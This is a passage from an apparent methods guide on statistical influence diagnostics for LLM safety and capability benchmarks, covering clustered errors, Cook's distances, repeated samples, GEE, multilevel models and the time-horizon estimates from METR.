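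*LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) applied this check to a regression with 22 tasks as clusters. With 4,999 repetitions, the p-value rose from 0.0002 to 0.0018. This did not threaten the conclusion, but the same ninefold increase would have mattered for an effect with an original p-value of 0.01. In the Dominican experiment, two versions of the bootstrap gave p-values of 0.089 and 0.091, closer to the 0.11 from CV3 than to the 0.046 from CV1.

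Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, are more pessimistic about clustered intervals. In their simulations of pass-or-fail benchmarks with 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions, both the ordinary interval and Miller's clustered interval contained the true success rate too rarely when the benchmark was small. Even with 100 independent questions, the ordinary 95% interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time.

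Their alternative is a Bayesian interval from a beta-binomial model. The analyst draws many pairs of values for the overall success rate and for how similar the clusters are, then weights each pair by the probability it gives to the observed results. The endpoints of the interval are percentiles of the weighted success rates. Of the methods they tried on clustered questions, only this one had the right coverage at every benchmark size.

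There are two reasons to be careful with that comparison. First, items within the simulated clusters were extremely correlated. ρ exceeds 0.5 about 63% of the time and is almost never below 0.1, which is closer to the correlation within DiagnosticIQ's rules than to that within BELLS-O's paraphrase sets. Second, the Bayesian method assumed the same distribution that generated the data, which guarantees correct coverage on average. Bowyer and colleagues partly address this objection by varying the true distribution in their other experiments, where the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the conventional ones. For a safety benchmark with a dozen templates, the Bayesian interval still seems the better choice, provided the analyst reports the assumed distribution for ρ.

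### Rare failures

Strong models fail so rarely on some benchmarks that one or two responses determine all the distances. If a model fails once on a benchmark with 25 scenarios and five runs of each, the scenario containing the failure has a distance of exactly 1, the highest possible value on the CV3 scale. The distance is also 1 if the model fails two or five times, all in the same scenario.

| Failures, all in one scenario | Failure rate | CV3 Cook's distance of that scenario | Probability that all fall in one scenario by chance |
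|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8% | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 1.6% | 1 | 3.2% |
| 5 | 4.0% | 1 | about 1 in 9 million |

The last column assumes that runs are independent, and any positive ρ would make the coincidences more likely. A single failure is no evidence of concentration, and two are weak evidence. Five in one scenario are very strong evidence that the runs share a cause, even though the Cook's distance is the same. With so few failures, an analyst should list them and read the responses before interpreting a distance.

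If the model never fails, every deletion leaves the failure rate at zero. The CV3 standard error is also zero, so the distances are undefined, and a logistic regression has no finite estimate. Bowyer and colleagues note that the conventional confidence interval shrinks to zero width in this case, as though the true rate were known exactly. For independent questions, they recommend a formula that starts from a uniform distribution over possible rates. It gives an upper limit of 2.9% for zero failures in 125 independent runs. If the five runs in each scenario always had the same outcome, the benchmark would contain only 25 independent observations, and the upper limit would be 13%.

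## Repeated samples and related models

When an evaluator draws several responses to each prompt, an analyst can also delete a single response. This check nearly always makes the result look stable, because the other responses to the same prompt stay in the data.

The older example that Kaur analysed, the 2023 Claude 2 model card, has five responses to each of 328 prompts, or 1,640 in total. Deleting one response changes the failure rate per response by at most 1/1,639 (0.06 percentage points), while deleting one prompt and its five responses can change it by up to 1/327 (0.31 points). Anthropic counted four bad prompts, a rate of 1.2%, and Kaur calculates an exact 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for that rate. Deleting one of the four lowers the rate per prompt by a quarter, to 0.9%.

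The limit of 0.06 points applies only to an average over responses. If one bad response is enough to count a prompt as bad, a single response can matter as much as a whole prompt. For example, if one of the four prompts had only one bad response out of five, deleting that response would reduce the number of bad prompts from four to three.

Sampling each prompt more times makes the response-level check even less informative. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, sampled 90 prompts 100 times each at temperature 0, where a model picks its most probable next token. With 9,000 responses per model, one response can move the failure rate by only 0.01 percentage points, while one prompt can move it by 1.1. Under the strictest definition of failure, GPT-OSS-20B failed in 1.26% of its responses. If it failed every time on one prompt,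 that prompt would account for 1.11 points of this rate, and deleting responses one at a time would not reveal it.

The formula for deleting a cluster also covers single responses. With N responses in total and m for each prompt, deleting the responses to prompt g one at a time gives shifts that add up to $m(\bar y_g-\bar y)/(N-1)$. Deleting the whole prompt shifts the rate by $m(\bar y_g-\bar y)/(N-m)$. The two are nearly equal, so an analyst who already has the response-level shifts can add them up by prompt, keeping their signs. Adding up Cook's distances doesn't work, because the squares of m equal shifts add up to only 1/m of the square of their sum. For a prompt with 100 identical outcomes, the summed Cook's distances would be about 100 times too small.

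Kaur makes a similar point about human red-teamers. An expert who sends a hundred probes, choosing each one based on the last reply, has run only one trial, so the natural unit to delete is the whole campaign.

### Agreement between repeated samples

Repeated samples at temperature 0 can be nearly identical. In *GYROval*, the benchmark of cultural values, 20 models answered each of about 225 items 30 or 50 times. The median correlation between answers to the same item was 0.985. Each model gave 6,338 to 11,200 usable answers, but at the median these carried only as much information as 227 independent ones.

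The choice of unit also changed a conclusion. *GYROval* tested whether translating the items into Russian altered the scores of 11 models on two scales, for 22 comparisons in total. With individual answers as the unit, 12 comparisons were significant, and 11 remained significant after a correction for multiple tests. With items as the unit, two were significant before the correction and none after it.

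Refusals of harmful requests vary more, especially at higher temperatures. Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, using five random seeds at each of four temperatures. An AI judge labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

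For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response had the same label as the majority of the 20 responses in 92.5% of cases. Larsen also compared single responses with the majority of the five responses at the same temperature. Agreement was 98.7% at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1, where taking the majority of three responses raised it to 94.8%. These figures somewhat overstate agreement, because the response being tested is always counted in the majority vote.

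The judge causes some of the disagreement. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 7B gave five identical responses to 154 of the prompts, but the judge still gave mixed labels for nine of those prompts.

A single response is an unbiased estimate of how often its prompt fails, and the errors largely cancel across 876 prompts. The overall failure rate therefore need not be off by 10 points even if one label in ten disagrees with the majority. But the errors don't cancel for an individual prompt, so with one sample, a prompt that fails half the time looks either influential or harmless by chance. At temperature 1, it is worth taking several samples before giving much weight to which prompts have the largest shifts. At temperature 0, extra samples mostly repeat the first, so new templates would be more useful.

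Unstable prompts can also form clusters. Larsen used keywords to find 112 copyright requests, and 89.3% of them fell below a stability threshold of 80% agreement, compared with none of the 15 self-harm requests. The full compliance rate for copyright requests was 45.9%, so the category contributes 5.9 points to the compliance rate on all 876 prompts, but deleting any one prompt changes that overall rate by at most about 0.1 points.

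### Averaging the samples for each prompt

If every prompt has the same number of samples, averaging them first changes neither the failure rate nor any prompt's influence on it. The pooled rate is

$$\frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}m\,\bar y_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bar y_i,$$

where n is the number of prompts and $\bar y_i$ is the failure rate for prompt i. Deleting a prompt removes one term from each sum, so the shifts are identical, and so is the CV3 standard error from deleting prompts. The same holds for linear regression coefficients if all the samples for a prompt have the same predictor values. Only the naive standard error changes, which is why Miller recommends averaging first.

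The average over prompts and the pooled rate diverge when prompts have different numbers of samples. Broadwater suggests sampling a prompt only until its estimated failure rate settles, which saves money but gives borderline prompts the most samples. Suppose 90 prompts never fail and get 20 samples each, while ten prompts fail half the time and get 100 each. The average over prompts is 5.0%, but the pooled rate is 17.9%. Deleting one of the ten borderline prompts lowers the average by 0.45 percentage points and the pooled rate by 1.19. The average over prompts is usually the better choice, because a prompt's weight should not depend on the evaluator's stopping rule.

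Averaging can also discard a predictor that varies within prompts, such as temperature. Broadwater drew 100 samples per prompt at temperature 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8. Averaging all 170 samples for each prompt would weight the prompts equally, but 59% of the samples would come from temperature 0. Broadwater matched the sample counts before comparing temperatures.

A majority vote changes the estimate even when every prompt has the same number of responses. A prompt that fails in two of five responses counts as 0.4 of a failure when responses are averaged, but as safe under a majority vote.

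### Crossed clusters

On most leaderboards, every model answers every template. Each response then belongs to two clusters, one for its model and one for its template, and neither is nested in the other. A simple model for the outcome of model j on template t is

$$y_{jt}=\mu+a_j+b_t+e_{jt}.$$

Here $a_j$ is common to all of a model's answers, $b_t$ is common to all answers to a template, and $e_{jt}$ is independent noise. If these have variances $\sigma_a^2$, $\sigma_b^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$, the mean over J models and T templates has variance

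$$\frac{\sigma_a^2}{J}+\frac{\sigma_b^2}{T}+\frac{\sigma_e^2}{JT}.$$

Deleting a template removes its $b_t$ but leaves every $a_j$ in the remaining data. Every template has answers from the same models, so the model effects cancel when we compare templates. The standard error from deleting templates therefore omits the first term, and the standard error from deleting models omits the second.

For example, suppose ten models are tested on 40 templates, with standard deviations of 5 points for models and 10 points each for templates and noise. The true standard error is 2.3 points, but deleting either templates or models gives an estimate of about 1.7. Cook's distances that use the variance from either deletion are nearly twice as large as they should be.

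Making each combination of model and template its own cluster would be worse. In the example, this would treat all 400 outcomes as independent and give a standard error of about 0.75 points. *Cluster-Robust Inference* warns against confusing this approach with two-way clustering. The usual two-way formula adds the variances for the two groupings and subtracts the variance for their combinations to avoid counting the noise twice.

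MacKinnon and colleagues recommend calculating leverage and influence separately for each grouping by running their `summclust` command twice. They point out that none of the standard errors from these runs is valid when two-way clustering is appropriate. The two-way version of CV1 can also be seriously unreliable if either grouping has few or very uneven clusters. They suggest combining it with a wild cluster bootstrap on the grouping with the fewest or most uneven clusters.

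The variance between models matters only if the conclusion is about models in general. If an evaluator wants to compare these ten models on templates of this kind, the models are fixed, and the variance from deleting templates is suitable.

In another invented benchmark, five models each answer ten templates of ten prompts. Template 1 has a faulty scoring rule that marks every response as unsafe. On the other nine templates, models A, B and C never fail. Models D and E, which share a base model, each fail on half the prompts in each of those templates. The failure rate over all 500 responses is 28%.

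| Deleted | Failure rate |
|---|---|
| Template 1 | 20.0% |
| Any other template | 28.9% |
| Model D | 21.3% |
| Models D and E | 10.0% |
| Model D's answers to template 1 | 26.5% |
| Models D and E, and template 1 | 0% |

Deleting template 1 tests whether the result depends on one scenario. Deleting model D tests whether a claim about models in general depends on one model, but it leaves in E, which has the same weakness. Deleting the whole family tests whether the claim holds for models with a different origin. Deleting only D's answers to template 1 would reveal a problem specific to that combination, but here it shows little. Deleting both the family and the template brings the rate to zero, so every failure comes from the family, the template or both.

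### Model families

In *GYROval*, Alice AI LLM and YandexGPT gave identical answers to all 214 items for which they had valid outputs. Deleting either model leaves an exact copy of those answers in the data, just as deleting one repeated response does.

Related models, though mostly not identical, may share a base model or safety training data. A developer may also have distilled one from another by training it on the other's outputs. Family is therefore usually the safer unit under the rule of deleting at the coarsest level with a plausible shared cause, although a small leaderboard may contain only two or three families.

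A model's name is only a rough guide to its family. In Larsen's tests, Qwen 2.5 7B refused 81.3% of the time and Qwen3 8B refused 92.5%. The older Qwen model was closer to Llama 3.1 8B, at 79.3%. Developers also may not disclose that one model was distilled from another. If item-level results are available, an analyst can use Yen's Q3 to look for related models, calculating it for pairs of models across items instead of pairs of items across models.

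### The GLM-5.3 case

A leave-one-model-out check can also be misleading when one model supplies most of the data. In *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation*, Pan and Pan (2026) studied tests of whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reaches its answers. Some of these tests include only problems the model answered correctly, and Pan and Pan asked whether this restriction biases the score.

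Four models answered arithmetic problems, then answered them again after one intermediate value in each problem was changed. If the second answer is right more often when the first was right, counting only problems that the model first got right inflates the score. The pooled odds ratio between the two outcomes was 1.70 (1 would mean no association), with a test statistic of z = 5.19.

The z-values for single deletions in the table are Pan and Pan's. The other values after deletion follow from their published counts.

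| Deleted | Observations left | z | Pooled odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,600 | 5.19 | 1.70 |
| GLM-5.3 | 600 | 2.24 | 1.47 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 1,300 | 4.80 | 1.73 |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 1,400 | 5.17 | 1.76 |
| GLM-5.2 | 1,500 | 5.17 | 1.72 |
| Both GLM models | 500 | 2.17 | 1.49 |
| Both DeepSeek models | 1,100 | 4.79 | 1.81 |

GLM-5.3 looks far more influential than any other model, but it also supplied 1,000 of the 1,600 observations. For an association of fixed strength, z grows roughly with the square root of the sample size. Size alone would therefore reduce it to

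$$5.19\times\sqrt{600/1600}\approx3.2.$$

Using the variance each model contributes to the test instead of its number of observations gives 3.1. Sample size therefore accounts for about 70% of the drop from 5.19 to 2.24.

The rest of the drop comes from a weaker association in the other three models. Their pooled odds ratio is 1.47, compared with 1.84 for GLM-5.3. The difference in log odds ratios is about 0.22, with a standard error of about the same size, so chance could easily explain it. The check provides little evidence that GLM-5.3 behaves differently from the other models.

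The sample sizes still raise a concern. In pilot runs of 100 problems, the score inflation was 8.8 points for GLM-5.3, 3.8 for DeepSeek-v4-flash and 1.6 for GLM-5.2. The final runs had 1,000 problems for GLM-5.3, 300 for DeepSeek-v4-flash and 100 for GLM-5.2, so the model with the largest pilot effect got the most weight. Weighting the four log odds ratios equally gives an odds ratio of 1.52 instead of 1.70.

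Deleting both GLM models gives nearly the same result as deleting GLM-5.3 alone. The association is still significant at the 5% level, but with only two families, this deletion just tests whether the association appears in the DeepSeek models.

### Model omissions in CulturalCrosswords

The riddle benchmark *CulturalCrosswords* (Saxton-Knight, Saxton-Knight and colleagues, 2026) has more balanced data. It tested 11 models on 53 crosswords in 42 languages. Every model answered every crossword and had equal weight, so none could dominate the results because of its sample size.

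The researchers gave the same clues in several formats and omitted each model in turn. The benchmark does not measure safety, but its published scores also make it possible to omit all of a developer's models at once. The table shows differences in the percentage of correct answers.

| Comparison | All 11 models | Omitting one model | Without OpenAI (3 models) | Without Google (4) | Without Anthropic (4) |
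|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain from giving answer lengths | 16.9 | 16.2 to 18.5 | 15.8 | 18.1 | 16.9 |
| Further gain from letter hints | 8.4 | 7.8 to 8.8 | 8.6 | 7.7 | 8.9 |
| Gain from adding the crossword layout to lengths | 2.8 | 2.2 to 4.2 | 1.0 | 2.5 | 5.2 |
| Advantage of listing answers over filling the grid | 26.6 | 22.2 to 29.1 | 33.6 | 13.6 | 31.6 |

No single omission reverses any of the four differences, and the gains from lengths and hints remain stable even when a whole model family is omitted. The other two differences are less stable. Without OpenAI's models, the gain from the crossword layout falls from 2.8 points to 1.0. Without Google's Gemini models, the advantage of listing answers falls by about half, although omitting one model never brings it below 22.2 points.

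Deleting four models would usually move an average further than deleting one, but deleting the Gemini models has an unusually large effect even for a set of four. Of the 330 ways to choose four of the 11 models, only four, including the Gemini set, lower the advantage to 13.6 points or less. The Gemini models did not all perform alike, however, since three scored 9% or less when they had to fill the grid, while Gemini 4 Argon scored 77.4%.

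The shared cause may be the test settings rather than the models. Saxton-Knight and colleagues used different output limits and methods for continuing interrupted answers depending on the provider. Deleting a family removes the effects of these settings along with the models, so the two can't be separated this way.

Their confidence intervals don't cover uncertainty from the choice of models either, because the resampling varied the languages and kept the 11 models fixed. The interval for the advantage of listing answers runs from 24.3 to 28.6 points, but omitting only Gemini 3.7 Flash lowers the estimate to 22.2.

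## Logistic and multilevel models

The role-play regression on the invented 200-prompt benchmark was linear, so it added the effect of role-play directly to a failure rate. With several predictors, this can give impossible failure rates. If a model fails on 3% of direct English requests and translation lowers the failure rate by 5 points on average, linear regression can predict −2% for translated direct requests.

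Logistic regression avoids this by adding effects on the scale of log-odds. With $\pi_i$ for the probability that the model fails on prompt i,

$$\log\frac{\pi_i}{1-\pi_i}=x_i^T\beta.$$

Any number on the right-hand side corresponds to a probability between 0 and 1. The method also gives each outcome its own variance, $\pi_i(1-\pi_i)$, so easy and hard prompts no longer share a single $s^2$. In the example with 8 failures in 20 role-play prompts and 10 in 180 direct ones, the role-play coefficient is 2.43 logits, so the odds of failure are 11.3 times as high with role-play.

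### The one-step approximation

In linear regression, an analyst can delete a cluster by subtracting its totals from the sums used to fit the model. This doesn't work in logistic regression, which weights each prompt by $\hat\pi_i(1-\hat\pi_i)$. Deleting a cluster changes the fitted probabilities and therefore the weights on all the remaining prompts, so the software has to refit the model iteratively.

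A one-step approximation stops after the first of those steps. It starts from the full estimate, keeps the old weights, and moves the coefficients once towards the best fit for the remaining data. For a plain failure rate, the approximate shift in log-odds is

$$\hat\beta-\hat\beta_{(g)}\approx\frac{\bar y-\bar y_{(g)}}{\bar y(1-\bar y)},$$

which is the exact shift in the rate divided by the variance of a single outcome. Deleting template A from the invented benchmark shifts the log-odds by 0.084, and the approximation gives 0.081. For template C, which has eight failures in ten prompts, the exact shift is 0.58 and the approximation gives only 0.46. The approximation works well for clusters that hardly matter and gets worse as influence grows.

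### Generalised estimating equations

Ordinary logistic regression treats prompts as independent. Generalised estimating equations (GEE) fit the same regression to clustered data without requiring a full probability model. The analyst chooses a working correlation, a guess at how outcomes in the same cluster are related. The simplest useful choice gives every pair of prompts in a template the same correlation ρ.

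Preisser and Qaqish extended one-step deletion to GEE in 1996. The formulas appear in SAS's *Case Deletion Diagnostic Statistics*, the manual page for software that computes them. Let $A_g$ be a diagonal matrix of the outcome variances in cluster g and $R_g$ the working correlation matrix. For logistic regression, the cluster's weight matrix is $W_g=A_g^{1/2}R_g^{-1}A_g^{1/2}$, and W without a subscript contains all the clusters' weights. After some rearrangement, the one-step shift is

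$$\hat\beta-\hat\beta_{(g)}\approx\left(X^TWX-X_g^TW_gX_g\right)^{-1}X_g^TW_gE_g,$$

where $E_g$ holds the residuals, each divided by its outcome's variance. The cluster-level Cook's distance is then

$$D_g=\frac{1}{p\hat\phi}\left(\hat\beta-\hat\beta_{(g)}\right)^TX^TWX\left(\hat\beta-\hat\beta_{(g)}\right),$$

where $\hat\phi$ is a scale factor, taken as 1 below. The variance behind this distance is only right if the working correlation is right.

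With equal correlations and no predictors, each prompt in a template of size m gets a weight of $1/[1+(m-1)\rho]$, the inverse of the design effect. The weighting shifts from equal weight per prompt at ρ = 0 to equal weight per template at ρ = 1, so the choice of ρ changes the estimate as well as its standard error. The table shows the effect of deleting template C.

| Working ρ | Rate with C | Rate without C | Log-odds shift, exact | Log-odds shift, one-step | Distance, exact | Distance, one-step |
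|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0% | 5.3% | 0.58 | 0.46 | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| 0.1 | 9.3% | 2.4% | 1.42 | 0.82 | 10.1 | 3.3 |

A working correlation of 0.1 more than doubles C's influence on the log-odds, because templates A and B get less weight. The exact distance also nearly doubles, but the one-step distance hardly changes.

The "exact" columns and the one-step formula both hold the correlation ρ fixed, which can hide part of the deletion's effect. Deleting C also lowers the estimate of ρ from 0.37 to roughly zero. After the deletion, the estimated failure rate is 1.8% if ρ stays at 0.37 and 5.3% if it is reset to zero. Either choice is defensible, depending on the question, so analysts should state whether they re-estimated ρ.

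SAS also computes a distance for deleting a single observation from a cluster. It subtracts the part of the observation's residual that the rest of its cluster predicts, then measures the influence of the remainder. An observation therefore has a large distance when it differs from its own cluster. At ρ = 0.1, deleting one failing prompt from C moves the log-odds by only 0.06. A lone failure in another ten-prompt template, at the same fitted rate, would have nearly three times the distance of each of C's eight failures. The observation-level distance is good for finding a mis-scored prompt in a sound template, but it doesn't make failures stand out in a template where most prompts fail.

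In some analyses, the correlation within clusters is itself of interest. *GEECORR* (Shing, Preisser and Zink, 2020) describes a SAS macro that fits one regression for the mean and another for this correlation, and reports each cluster's influence on both sets of coefficients. On a benchmark like the invented one, the influence on the correlation regression would be worth checking.

Shing and colleagues also point out that the means of two binary outcomes limit how strongly they can be correlated, especially when the means are very different. If a model fails on one prompt 1% of the time and on another 50% of the time, the correlation between the outcomes can't exceed 0.10, so a template that mixes such prompts can't have a single working correlation of 0.37. They add that the usual GEE variance estimate is too small with fewer than about 40 or 50 clusters, or 80 to 100 for the correlation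 coefficients, and many safety benchmarks have fewer templates than that.

### When a deletion removes every failure

The one-step approximation is useless when one cluster contains all the failures. In the hypothetical benchmark of 25 scenarios with five runs each, the agent fails all five runs of one scenario and no others. The failure rate is 4%, or −3.18 in log-odds. Without that scenario, there are no failures in 120 runs. The fit keeps improving as the estimated log-odds fall, so the logistic estimate is minus infinity.

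The one-step approximation gives −4.22, a plausible-looking value that corresponds to a failure rate of 1.4%. But the approximate shift is always $1/(1-\bar y)$ when one cluster has all the failures, because the failure rate then changes by $\bar y$. For rare failures this is about one logit, whatever the size of the benchmark.

The same thing can happen to a single coefficient even when failures remain elsewhere. Without template C, all the role-play prompts in the invented benchmark come from template D, where the model never fails. The exact role-play coefficient is therefore minus infinity, but the one-step value is +0.76, which would mean that role-play doubles the odds of failure.

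Statisticians call this problem separation. Each further step of the fitting algorithm lowers the estimate by about one logit, so running it for longer doesn't solve the problem. The software eventually stops at a large negative estimate that depends on its stopping rule, usually with a very large standard error.

Before deleting a cluster, it is safest to first check whether every group defined by the predictors would still contain both failures and safe responses. This check catches the simplest kind of separation but can miss separation caused by combinations of predictors. The analyst can then use one-step distances to screen the other clusters, and should refit the model exactly without each cluster that either check flags. With a few dozen templates, refitting after every deletion takes little computing time and makes the screening unnecessary.

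If an exact refit has no finite estimate, the analyst should state this and give the counts. The change in the failure rate, here from 4% to 0%, is still well defined. The analyst can also get a finite log-odds estimate by adding a prior distribution, but the result depends heavily on the prior. For zero failures in 120 runs, a uniform prior on the failure rate gives a posterior mean corresponding to −4.8 logits. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, gives −5.5.

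### Distances for effects and for variances

A multilevel model estimates how much clusters differ, where GEE treats the correlation mainly as something to allow for. In the simplest version, each cluster has its own random intercept:

$$y_{gi}=x_{gi}^T\beta+b_g+\varepsilon_{gi}.$$

The $b_g$ come from a normal distribution with variance $\sigma_b^2$, and the item-level errors have variance $\sigma^2$. The coefficients in β are called fixed effects, and the two variances are called variance components.

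Deleting data can change either kind of estimate, so Christensen, Pearson and Johnson proposed separate distances in 1992. Jones, Campbell and Liu (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Influential Outlier Detection for Mixed Effects and Multi-Level Models*, restate them. With $\hat\zeta$ for the pair of estimated variances, they are

$$C=\frac{1}{p}\left(\hat\beta-\hat\beta_{(\cdot)}\right)^T\widehat{\operatorname{Var}}(\hat\beta)^{-1}\left(\hat\beta-\hat\beta_{(\cdot)}\right),$$

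$$R=\left(\hat\zeta-\hat\zeta_{(\cdot)}\right)^T\widehat{\operatorname{Var}}(\hat\zeta)^{-1}\left(\hat\zeta-\hat\zeta_{(\cdot)}\right).$$

The subscript $(\cdot)$ stands for the deletion of either one item or one cluster, so there are four distances. R isn't divided by the number of parameters, so a cut-off for C doesn't apply to R.

A cluster can barely change the failure rate and still determine the estimated variance between templates. Suppose a benchmark has 100 templates of ten prompts each. In 99 of the templates, the model fails on 98 of the 990 prompts, and these failures are spread across templates about as evenly as chance would produce. In the last template, it fails on all ten. Deleting that template lowers the failure rate only from 10.8% to 9.9%, but it lowers the estimated standard deviation between templates from 9 percentage points to zero.

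The template's Cook's distance for the failure rate is 0.48 on the CV3 scale, which is below the common cut-off of 1 but above the relative cut-off of 4/G. In the data, 99 templates are indistinguishable from one another and one is very different. An analyst who read only the variance estimate would instead conclude that this model's failure rate differs a good deal from template to template.

The distance R needs careful interpretation in this example because a variance can't be negative. The usual estimate of a variance's uncertainty assumes that the variance is well above zero, but here it is estimated as zero after the deletion. Reporting both standard deviations, 9 points and zero, is clearer than reporting a single value of R.

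### Partial pooling

A multilevel model doesn't take each template's observed failure rate at face value. It pulls the rate towards the overall mean, which is called partial pooling. In the linear version, the estimated rate for template g is

$$\hat\pi_g=\hat\mu+\lambda_g\left(\bar y_g-\hat\mu\right),\qquad \lambda_g=\frac{N_g\rho}{1+(N_g-1)\rho},$$

where $\hat\mu$ is the estimated mean and ρ equals $\sigma_b^2/(\sigma_b^2+\sigma^2)$. If ρ is zero, every template gets the overall mean. As ρ or the template's size grows, the estimate moves closer to the observed rate.

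Pooling is sensible for small, noisy templates, but it can hide an unusual one. At ρ = 0.1, it shrinks template C's failure rate from an observed 80% to an estimated 47%, so a list of pooled rates would understate C's observed rate by 33 points.

An unusual template also affects how strongly the others are pooled. The next table uses ρ = 0.37 for the full invented benchmark and ρ = 0 after C is deleted.

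| Template | Observed rate | Pooled rate, all data | Pooled rate without C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 10.0% | 5.3% |
| B | 5% | 5.2% | 5.3% |
| C | 80% | 70% | deleted |
| D to J (each) | 0% | 1.4% | 5.3% |

Deleting C nearly quadruples the estimated failure rate for seven templates in which the model never failed. It also nearly halves the estimate for A. The overall rate falls, but most individual estimates rise because, without C, there is no evidence that the templates differ.

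A multilevel logistic model pools log-odds instead of rates, and its intercept describes a template with a random effect of zero. The failure rate in such a template can be far from the average across templates. If the random intercepts have a standard deviation of 2 logits, for example, an average rate of 9% corresponds to a rate of about 3% in such a template. The analyst therefore has to say whether the reported effect of a deletion is on the intercept or on the average rate. Even with partial pooling, the intercept has no finite estimate if every failure is in the deleted template, which is a case of separation.

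### A metric that works with any model

The distances above need a model with coefficients. Jones and colleagues propose a metric that also works with multilevel random forests and boosted trees, which have no coefficients. The metric starts with SHAP values, which divide a prediction into each predictor's contribution. A normalising flow, a neural network that computes a reversible transformation, maps these contributions to a normal distribution. A second flow does the same for the residuals.

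For each observation, the metric multiplies the squared standardised residual by the squared distance of the transformed SHAP values from their centre. It is modelled on Cook's distance but uses the SHAP distance instead of leverage. For clusters, it uses the SHAP values of cluster-level predictors and the estimated random intercept. If the transformations work and the two factors are independent, the product has a known distribution, so the analyst can calculate a cut-off without simulation.

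Jones and colleagues tested the metric on simulated results for 100 schools with 30 students each. They made three students and five schools unusual, and varied how unusual each of the five schools was.

| Method | Planted students found (of 3) | Planted schools found (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Cook's distance, fixed effects | 3 | 3 |
| Cook's distance, variance components | 0 | 1 |
| New metric, linear model | 3 | 3 |
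| New metric, random forest | 3 | 4 |

The random forest version found one more school, but it also flagged one ordinary school. At the 1% level, the linear version flagged 41 other students, compared with about 30 expected by chance among 3,000. With the linear model, the new metric did no better than the fixed-effects distance, and one simulated dataset isn't enough to establish which method is better.

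They also applied it to mathematics scores from 352 schools in Singapore and the Philippines. When they left country out of the model, the school intercepts formed two groups, and a reference distribution with two peaks fitted much better than one with a single peak. A benchmark's template effects could split in the same way if the analyst left out an important predictor, such as language. After they added country and several other predictors, the number of flagged schools rose from two to five.

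The metric would be hard to use on most safety benchmarks. It doesn't delete any data, so it can't show how far deleting a cluster would move a failure rate. Without predictors at the template level, it reduces to the size of the estimated random intercept, which partial pooling has already shrunk. The flows also need enough clusters to learn a distribution, and the researchers considered even 100 schools too few to try a two-peaked distribution at the school level. They tested only continuous outcomes with one grouping of the data, so the metric's performance on pass-or-fail results or crossed clusters is unknown.

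### METR's time horizons

The research non-profit METR uses logistic regression to estimate an AI model's time horizon, which is the length of software task, in human working time, that the model completes with 50% probability. Time horizon measures capability, but it features heavily in debates about AI risk. The 228 tasks in version 1.1 are clustered into 79 families of related tasks.

METR's original method, as Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, describe it, fits a curve for each AI model j:

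$$\log\frac{p_j(t)}{1-p_j(t)}=\alpha_j-\beta_j\log_2 t.$$

Here $p_j(t)$ is the probability of success on a task that takes a person $t$ minutes. Setting it to one half gives a horizon of $2^{\alpha_j/\beta_j}$ minutes. Because the horizon depends on a ratio, small shifts in the coefficients can change it a lot. If $\alpha_j = 4$ and $\beta_j = 0.8$, the horizon is 32 minutes. If deleting a family changed them to 4.2 and 0.7, the horizon would double to 64 minutes. An influence analysis should therefore recalculate the horizon after each deletion rather than rely on a Cook's distance for the two coefficients.

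The fit weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks then has four times the total weight of a single-task family, instead of 16 times. This reduces the influence of large families without weighting all families equally, but it doesn't make the tasks within a family independent.

Repeated runs of the same task are also far from independent under this curve. Nguyen and Fithian calculate that about 60% of the sets of runs would be unanimous if the fitted probabilities were right and the runs were independent, but the actual share is 83%. One of their alternative models includes a random effect for each family and a correlation between repeated runs.

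They also replaced the straight line with a flexible curve shared by all the AI models. On this curve, difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30, then rises again. On held-out families, their two new statistical models scored better on all 12 measures than a version of METR's fit with a common slope. The estimates changed most for AI models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some moved outside METR's original 95% intervals.

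A straight line can't follow the flat stretch, so a family of ten-minute tasks may pull the whole line up or down. Deleting that family could change the estimated horizon a lot even if nothing is wrong with its tasks. An analyst who finds an influential family should repeat the deletion with the flexible curve before concluding that the family's tasks are flawed.

Their cross-validation removes about 16 families at a time, but it does so to score predictions. Deleting the families one at a time would take 79 refits for each AI model, or 2,054 for the 26 they studied, which takes little compute for a two-coefficient regression. If the AI models share a slope, each refit covers all of them, and deleting a single family can change every model's horizon.

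Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, computed intervals by resampling whole families 1,000 times, and checked every draw for separation and other failed fits. Zhao excluded from the counts any interval with more than 5% failed draws. This check also gives a rough warning of influential families. With 79 families, a given family is missing from about 37% of draws, so if all of an AI model's successes were in one family, over a third of the draws would fail. About 13% would fail if the successes were spread over two families, and just under the 5% cutoff if they were spread over three.

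Zhao tested whether an agent's risk of failure per minute falls as a task goes on, as some earlier analyses had concluded. The repeated runs gave no evidence that it does. With all the version 1.1 tasks, the intervals for nine of ten leading AI models suggested a rising risk. That number fell to six when Zhao weighted all tasks equally, and to zero when Zhao kept only the tasks that people had completed while being timed.

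That last restriction deletes one large group. According to Nguyen and Fithian, experts estimated the human time for 29% of the tasks because usable measurements were unavailable. Having fewer tasks also widens the intervals, so the drop from nine to zero doesn't prove that the estimated times caused the result, but it is a good reason to treat the source of the timing as a cluster. The interpretation as a risk within tasks also assumes that the first steps of a long task are as easy as they would be alone, which wasn't true in Zhao's own experiments on arithmetic chains.

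Jonas Moss also re-analysed the data, allowing tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. According to Zhao, this changed the horizon for 80% success by about a factor of ten. The choice of statistical model can evidently affect the estimate more than any single task family is likely to.

### Item-response models of safety benchmarks

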